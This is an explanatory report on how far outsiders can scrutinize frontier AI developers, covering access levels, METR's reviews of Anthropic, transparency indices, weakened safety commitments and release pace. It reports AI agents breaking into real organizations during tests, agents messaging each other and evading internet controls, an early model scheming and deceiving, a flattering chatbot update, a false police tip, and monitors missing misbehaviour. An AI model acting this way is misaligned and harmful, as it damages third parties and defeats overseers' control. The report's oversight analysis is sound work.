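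The best protection against this mistake is a measure that the organization does not control. Dranove and colleagues used hospital admissions for heart attacks, which let them see what happened to patients whom surgeons turned away. The pilot survey could have provided such a measure for airlines if what pilots told interviewers had been compared with what they had reported. But the interviewers did not record each pilot's airline, and pilots might have been less frank if the interviewers had done so.

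## How much can outsiders see of a frontier AI developer's work?

Most of what outsiders know about an AI developer's safety comes from the developer. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but the public learns little about how the company trained it or how staff used it before its release. Developers now invite a few outsiders to see much more, though these outsiders may not be free to publish the most informative parts.

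### From training to retirement

Access varies between companies and depends mostly on what each one agrees to. At the more open developers in late 2026, it looks roughly like this:

| Stage | The public | A third-party evaluator | A government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Almost nothing until the company publishes a short account | Usually nothing, though Anthropic has shared some records | What the company agrees to share |
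| Testing before release | Results the company chooses to publish | Its own tests, if invited | Its own tests, by agreement |
| Internal deployment | Summaries from a few companies | Internal reports and records at a few companies | Very little that anyone has made public |
| Release | The model and its system card | The same, sometimes with fewer safeguards | The same, sometimes with fewer safeguards |
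| Use by customers | Their own conversations, and incidents that somebody reveals | Selected records, if the company provides them | Tests of the public version |
| Retirement | The date when customers lose access | Further tests only if the company keeps the model available | Further tests only if the company keeps the model available |

Outsiders can follow a nuclear plant much more easily than a frontier AI developer. The NRC posts a company's licence application before deciding on it, leaving out proprietary and security details. Once the plant is running, the agency posts its inspection reports and most of the event notices that operators telephone in. Some information stays private, including INPO's grades. But government inspectors write the inspection reports, whereas an AI model's system card comes from the company selling it. No American law requires an AI developer to get a licence,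 so outsiders have no equivalent application to read.

### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an outsider who can only send a model questions will miss many of its faults. There are roughly five levels of access:

1. **Queries only.** An outsider with an ordinary account can show that a model will do something dangerous, as the GAO did when it got four chatbots to plan attacks. Showing that a model won't do something is much harder. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it.
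2. **Reduced safeguards.** Companies put filters around a model to block dangerous requests. With the filters off, a tester can find out what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in this way. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice at the time.
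3. **Reasoning traces.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide this text or show customers a summary. It can help a tester distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice, or notice that the model has recognized a test. But if the company rewarded the model for acceptable-looking reasoning during training, the text is less reliable, so the tester also needs to know how the company trained it.
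4. **Internals.** With access to a model's parameters, researchers can retrain it to bring out abilities it does not normally show, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. Researchers still have trouble interpreting that activity. Anyone can do this work on a model whose parameters are public.
5. **Company records.** Security reviews, incident logs, staff interviews and transcripts of what models did inside the company can establish whether it ran the tests it promised and whether anyone acted on the results. Testing the model itself reveals none of this.

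Even with complete access to a model's parameters, outsiders would not see an ordinary lapse, such as an internet connection left open during a test. Access to records may therefore be more useful than its place on a list of technical methods suggests.

### The models that only staff can use

Internal deployment is probably the most important stage to watch. Staff may give an unreleased model wide access to the company's systems, including its research on the next model. A fault at this stage could affect later models as well as the current one, and customers cannot notice it because they do not have access to the model.

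In July 2026 Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one that it called only Model 2. The public learned about it from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report also covers how the company reviews a model before staff start using it and how it monitors that use. That is more than most companies publish, but outsiders could not test Model 2 to check Anthropic's description of it.

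*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warned that developers might use their best systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions, without regulators knowing. California has since narrowed this gap a little with SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so residents and journalists cannot read them.

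Companies have also been reluctant to bind themselves. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the new laws contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A detailed rule about monitoring could indeed be out of date within months, but without any fixed commitment, outsiders have nothing to compare the company's conduct with.

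METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside look at internal use so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which examined the risk that AI agents inside a company could start operating outside its control. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not made it remove anything important to its conclusions. In a June progress report, METR (2026) favoured deeper access and regular assessments of whole companies over judging one model at its release. A review at release can come after months of internal use, and may never happen for a model that the company only uses internally.

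### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims that nobody intended) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

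The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, it could rise with the next, more capable model.

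The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in monitoring, one of Anthropic's main protections. The reviewers could warn readers about this, but readers could not see the examples and judge for themselves.

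Even the internal version contained only what Anthropic knew and had chosen to write down. Anthropic's investigation of break-ins by its models shows how much this can leave out. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, the company disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search that covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for an AI model to review, and Anthropic found no other cases as severe. Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in itself, but it did so because METR was going to look at the records, and the prospect of inspection had a similar effect at Diablo Canyon.

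METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims several times before, with different access each time:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.
- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it showed METR five passages that it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.
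- In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR was persuaded mostly by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

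In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with access comparable to that of staff. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

The first results appeared on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found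 most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

METR had much better access in November than for the October review, but the public saw a smaller share of what mattered. That is a reasonable trade-off if readers trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that they might hesitate because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and because companies' training may have just taught models to do well on the tests. When experts lack an agreed method, other experts need to see the evidence to check their reasoning. They have less need to see the evidence behind an NRC inspector's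 verdict on a valve, because engineers mostly agree on how a valve should work.

### What companies disclose, and what they change quietly

Developers sometimes volunteer more than other hazardous industries do. NASA, for example, withheld its survey of pilots for years. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in some of its classifiers, which help block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing other alarming facts it could have withheld, including that it trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

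AI companies differ widely in how much they disclose, so one company's report is a poor guide to the whole industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored highest that year, at 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

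Part of the fall may come from changes in the indicators and the companies included, so the averages are not strictly comparable. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully disclosing poor precautions.

Outsiders also need to know when a company changes its promises. Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the frameworks of twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, covering 710 commitments. For each important change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. Eight of the pairs had such an account, and these contained 392 changes:

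| How the company's account treated the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned it only in general terms | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

Across the twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In their accounts of the changes, companies failed to identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020 to 2024. It dropped the number and the dates, but its announcement described its thresholds as sharper. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access,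 but the next version of its commitments left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion. OpenAI did not mention this among the twelve items in its list of changes.

Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every change for most revisions, but it did not do so for its largest one. Zhu found 86 important changes in that revision and no mention of 27 of them.

The 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 34 percent figure. Zhu was the only human to classify the changes and otherwise relied on Claude models, which often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change clearly or only in general terms. The results also depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the accounts omitted only 20 percent of the changes. Nobody has made the same count for nuclear plants or airlines, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually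 quiet about such changes. Zhu does not accuse the companies of hiding anything, since the people who write these accounts may just be more interested in what they have added.

### Would the reasons for secrecy justify refusing vetted outsiders?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Companies also have to protect their customers' privacy and prevent theft of their models. These are good reasons not to put some information on the internet, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a few people who have passed background checks and signed confidentiality agreements.

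Security is the most serious objection to outside access, because everyone who can copy a model's parameters gives thieves one more person to bribe or hack. But evaluators can study a model on the company's computers without taking a copy, and METR's team at Anthropic already uses company equipment. Six more people add little risk at a company where many employees have similar access.

The risk of misuse comes mostly from what evaluators publish. A detailed description of how to get around a safeguard against biological weapons should stay secret, but a government tester may need it to judge whether the safeguard works. Privacy matters when evaluators want to read customers' conversations, but much less for internal tests and training runs, which involve few real customers and where some of the most serious incidents have happened.

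Trade secrets are harder to protect. An evaluator who works with several developers, as METR does, may learn something at one that would help another, and can't unlearn it. Anthropic said the purpose of its November redactions was to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". People who worry about the speed of AI development may also want that information kept secret. But companies could solve much of the problem by restricting what evaluators may discuss and where they may work next. Anthropic already wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess.

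None of these reasons covers information that is merely embarrassing, but outsiders have trouble telling whether a company removed a passage to protect a secret or its reputation. METR may disclose when a conclusion depends on redacted evidence, which gives readers some warning. In nuclear licensing, an intervenor can ask to see proprietary documents under a confidentiality order, and a judge can rule on the request if the company objects. An AI developer usually decides for itself which outsiders to admit and what to show them.

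## Who watches AI developers, and what have they caught?

AI developers choose which outsiders get inside access, so most of the people who monitor their safety rely on published documents. They are a fairly small group of non-profits, reporters and individual analysts. They have been good at catching broken promises but have rarely been the first to notice a model doing something dangerous, because such behavior has mostly appeared in private tests.

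### Reading, testing and reporting

Some groups compare what companies promised with what they did. The Midas Project, a non-profit, campaigns publicly for AI companies to regulate themselves better. Its first major campaign called on Cognition, a start-up that makes coding agents, to publish a safety policy. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares them. Twenty companies had promised such a policy by the time twelve had published one.

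Often, this work only requires patiently comparing two documents. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's findings, reports that xAI published its framework in August 2025, six months late. The framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

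METR and Apollo Research mostly work by invitation. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in later versions. Testers can also find faults in products already on sale. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, another non-profit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

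General reporters mostly cover AI developers when something goes wrong or an insider talks, while specialist outlets follow them every week. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in *Transformer*, compares three federal bills on frontier AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A few individuals, including Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages, and publish what they find. The programmer Simon Willison put the companies' statements about the Hugging Face break-in into a single timeline (Willison, 2026).

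### Grading the companies

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The institute's staff collected public documents up to June 3, 2026, and sent nine companies a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

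| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
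| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this meant that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

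The ranking is probably right about large differences. Anthropic, for example, publishes far more about its safety work than Mistral. Small differences mean much less. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when a C+ is worth 2.3. The panel had also gained a member since the last edition, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI got worse or the panel got stricter.

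More seriously, the institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It also struggles to distinguish a company with poor precautions from one that has good precautions but says little about them. The survey was meant to fill some of these gaps. Five companies answered it in December 2025, which the institute called a win for transparency (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

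The institute also grades companies on their response to its own campaigns. One indicator is whether a company answered the index's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reject that statement and still test its models carefully.

Other critics object to what a single grade leaves out. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that Anthropic, which ranked first, was also facing questions about a reported link between its technology and a deadly missile strike on a girls' school in Iran.

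By June 3, Claude models had already broken into real organizations' systems during tests, and OpenAI's agents had found a way around the controls on their internet access. The index's reviewers could not consider these incidents because they were not public. The reviewers gave both companies a C+ for risk assessment and ranked OpenAI first in that area.

### Eleven lapses

The table lists prominent lapses at AI developers from 2024 to 2026 and who noticed them first.

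| Lapse | Who noticed first | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, reported in 2024 | Employees, who told a journalist | At least a year | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro released without a model card, March 2025 | Journalists and analysts | About a week | Google published a card three weeks after release |
| ChatGPT update that flattered users, April 2025 | Some of OpenAI's testers, then users | Days | OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days |
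| Scheming by an early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research | Caught before release | Anthropic changed later versions |
| GPT-5.3-Codex released without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require, February 2026 | The Midas Project and analysts | About a week | OpenAI called its own rule ambiguous |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | Days | OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring |
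| Three break-ins by Claude models, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to three months | Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests |
| A fourth break-in by Claude, January 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About seven months | Anthropic searched far more records |
| Claude Mythos 5 affects real people and organizations in a UK government test, 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Anthropic assessed the model's behaviour |
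| Meta and Google models enter real companies' systems, disclosed August and September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Both companies confirmed the cases |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police site, July 2026 | Anthropic | About two months to detect and report | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

Journalism's clearest success was exposing OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, had refused to sign. OpenAI abandoned the terms within about a week. As with The Seattle Times' work on Boeing, insiders knew the facts and a reporter made them public.

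Journalists and watchdog groups were not the first to notice any of the break-ins. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion with its own AI-based alarm system and announced it on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

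People at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages on a shared server and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI said that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages, and acknowledged that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Nobody outside OpenAI had the chance to read the alerts, though an outsider might have missed their significance too.

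Most victims are less well equipped than Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude broke into three organizations and that the two Anthropic had reached had not noticed. Irregular, the outside company whose test environments Claude was using, had not noticed either. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files, marked as spam, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026.

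Publicity still helped uncover other cases. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later, and by the next day Anthropic had found all three break-ins. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported the incident from its own testing (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). Meta announced its case a day later. It blamed an error by its testing partner that had given the model internet access, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Only Anthropic is known to have searched because of another company's disclosure, but the timing suggests that others may have done the same. Johnson's study of workplace inspections similarly found that publicity about one company changed conduct at others nearby.

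### Cases that nobody found

The table includes only failures that somebody detected and made public, so it cannot show what share of all failures outsiders catch. Companies may announce only a small fraction of the problems they find, in which case the table overstates how much the public learns. It also overstates how much the companies know if dangerous behaviour often leaves no trace that anyone recognizes.

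The tally, like a count of pilots' reports, can also make frank organizations look worse. Anthropic's models appear in five of the eleven rows, which may mean that they misbehave more or that the company searched harder and published more. The tally also depends on which cases it includes, and a list with more broken promises and fewer break-ins would give watchdog groups a better record.

Even a company's own search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in, though its second was far more thorough. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems it was attacking as simulated.

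### Skill, money and permission

The people who can examine a frontier model are also the people AI companies most want to hire. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the better-paid public employers in the field, has advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and the top of that range is about an eighth of OpenAI's average award. Demand for these people will soon rise, because Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

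People move between AI developers and the groups that scrutinize them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and evaluators with such experience know what to ask for. Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety groups, before he joined Anthropic, where he helped write *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR then reviewed. These moves spread knowledge, but they also mean that watchers may be assessing friends, former colleagues or future employers.

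An outsider's computing costs depend on what they want to prove. FAR.AI's results suggest that it can be cheap to show that a weak safeguard fails. Broad testing costs more. In 2025, Princeton researchers spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine tests of agents' abilities, a large sum for a university group but trivial for a developer. Even if a company handed over its transcripts, few non-profits could afford to process 481 million of them, as Anthropic did in its second search.

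Some trackers depend on one person's spare time or interest. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two websites that assessed companies' safety practices. When the institute prepared its 2026 index, neither site had been updated since September 2025. The institute still used one, but had to add the newer research itself.

Outsiders also need the company's permission. A company's terms of service usually let it close the account of anyone who tests its product in ways it dislikes. Midjourney, an image generator company, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its product could reproduce frames from films. Critics may also face legal demands, such as the subpoenas OpenAI sent to several non-profits in 2025. METR's access for investigating the Claude break-ins lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.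 An evaluator in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR has still criticized Anthropic's risk reports, but readers cannot know what a more independent reviewer would have said.

Funding raises similar doubts. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Much of the field relies on a few wealthy donors, some of whom have stakes in the companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Readers who see Anthropic at the top of the institute's index should know about this connection, though it does not show that the institute favoured the company, to which it gave a C+ and some harsh comments.

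Research groups that take companies' money can also fail to be open about it. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research group, to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

### When the critics are wrong

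Companies complain that some of their critics are partisan. In 2025, OpenAI suggested that non-profits opposing its plans might be working for competitors, particularly Elon Musk, who owns xAI and was suing OpenAI. Musk did give the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but the institute is very unlikely to be working for him, since it gave xAI an F.

Critics also make mistakes. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent in three months. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse, which the company denied. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one "not prime", whether or not the number was prime. The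 model's usual answer had changed, but the test could not show that it had lost an ability. Others could spot the mistake quickly because the researchers had published their data.

Gallagher makes a smaller error in writing that a later xAI model had an "honesty rate" of 49 percent, just below the limit, because the limit applied to the rate of lying.

Some disputes are hard to settle because only the company has the evidence. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of its Gemini model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and that it had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that users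 had been using an unannounced model for seven days. That is plausible, but confirming it would require access to Google's records.

Companies can be wrong about their own models too. In July Anthropic said the Claude break-ins were closer to an operational failure than a fault in how its models behaved. In September, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Outsiders who doubted the first explanation had little evidence to test it against, because Anthropic had not yet published any of the transcripts.

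### The Union of Concerned Scientists, fifty years earlier

Today's watchers compare well in money and staff with the Union of Concerned Scientists of the early 1970s. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daniel Ford, a young economist, did much of the Union's work on emergency core cooling. METR recently placed six people inside one company. In 2021, one donor gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

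But Kendall and Ford had advantages that are hard to buy. The physics of cooling a reactor was in textbooks, so a good physicist from another speciality could learn it. The crucial experiments took place at government laboratories, where no power company could stop the staff from passing documents to critics. Kendall worked for a university, which did not need the reactor makers' permission to employ him. The nearest equivalent in AI to those government laboratories is the UK AI Security Institute. It found a serious incident, but it tests unreleased models only when the companies agree.

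Kendall and Ford also worked for groups that were formal parties to the hearings, so Ford could question the government's reactor experts on the record for days, and they had to answer. By contrast, Google could decide how much to tell the Midas Project about Deep Think.

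## Is there time to scrutinize a model before the next one arrives?

Kendall and Ford criticized reactors that would run for decades, so their work on core cooling was still relevant years later. People who study AI models have much less time. Anthropic launched new models 13 times in the year to early December 2026, and several outside reviews of its safety claims came out after it had launched a stronger model.

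### One developer's year

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The date for Mythos Preview comes from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, and the date for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Announcements*. The last column counts only models stronger overall than anything Anthropic had launched before. The count starts from Claude Opus 4.5, launched on November 24, 2025.

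| Launch in 2026 | Claude model | Days since the previous launch | Days since the previous strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 73 |
| February 17 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview (by invitation) | 49 | 61 |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 | 9 | |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 | 63 |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 | 21 | |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | 24 | |
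| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 | 84 |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 | 21 | |
| September 28 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | |
| October 7 | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 | 69 |

More than half of the gaps between launches were three weeks or less, but many of these models were cheaper rather than more capable. The strongest models came ten weeks apart on average, which is a fairer measure of how long outsiders have to study a model before it is out of date.

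### How long do outside testers get?

Developers publish release dates, but it is harder to find out how long outsiders had with a model beforehand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design among those that tested the model before release, but readers can't tell from a list of testers whether they had three days or three months.

The best-known figures come from an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. METR said at the time that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model for a relatively short time and with simple set-ups, so a longer effort might have brought out more of its abilities.

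The wait for a published outside assessment is easier to measure:

| Subject | Starting date | Outside assessment | Days | Anthropic launches in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, sabotage risk | Release, August 5, 2025 | METR, October 28, 2025 | 84 | 2 |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage risk | Release, February 5, 2026 | METR, March 12 | 35 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6, automated research | Release, February 5 | METR, May 8 | 92 | 3 |
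| Mythos 5, break-in during a test | Release, June 9 | UK AI Security Institute, first report August 4 | 56 | 2 |
| The same break-in | Release, June 9 | Institute's fuller investigation, October 23 | 136 | 6 |

The quickest of these was METR's (2026) review of Opus 4.6, published five weeks after the model's release. The slower review of the same model, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), was more seriously out of date. It notes that its conclusions do not apply to Mythos Preview, which selected organizations had been using for a month.

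### A review of July, published in October

Anthropic's August risk report described the company's position as of July 15, 2026, and was published 30 days later. A blogger at ai.rud.is posted a reading of the 186-page document the next day, but the METR review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared on October 20, 67 days after the report was published and 97 days after the date it described.

In those 97 days, Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed 20 days after the review. Someone who turned to the review in late October to decide whether Anthropic's current models were safe would have read about the models the company had more than three months earlier.

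The review's criticism of Anthropic's methods probably still applied in October, since a company is unlikely to replace its whole approach in three months. The reviewers' conclusion that the risk was low went out of date faster, because it relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and new models are more capable.

Checking a model does not necessarily take 97 days. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight, and nearly a third of the 97 days passed before they had a finished report to review. A team already inside the company could have started sooner.

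### Reactors and aircraft take years

The owner of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would introduce about twenty models in that time, each stronger than the last. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA certified it in March 2017. After two of the aircraft crashed, the FAA took 20 months to let the 737 MAX fly again.

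AI models may not need reviews that long. A new reactor's licence lasts 40 years, while Anthropic regularly retires older models, according to its *Model deprecations*. A developer can also withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after launch, because of a US government order on export controls, and began restoring it on July 1. But withdrawing a model does not undo attacks already carried out with it or affect stolen copies.

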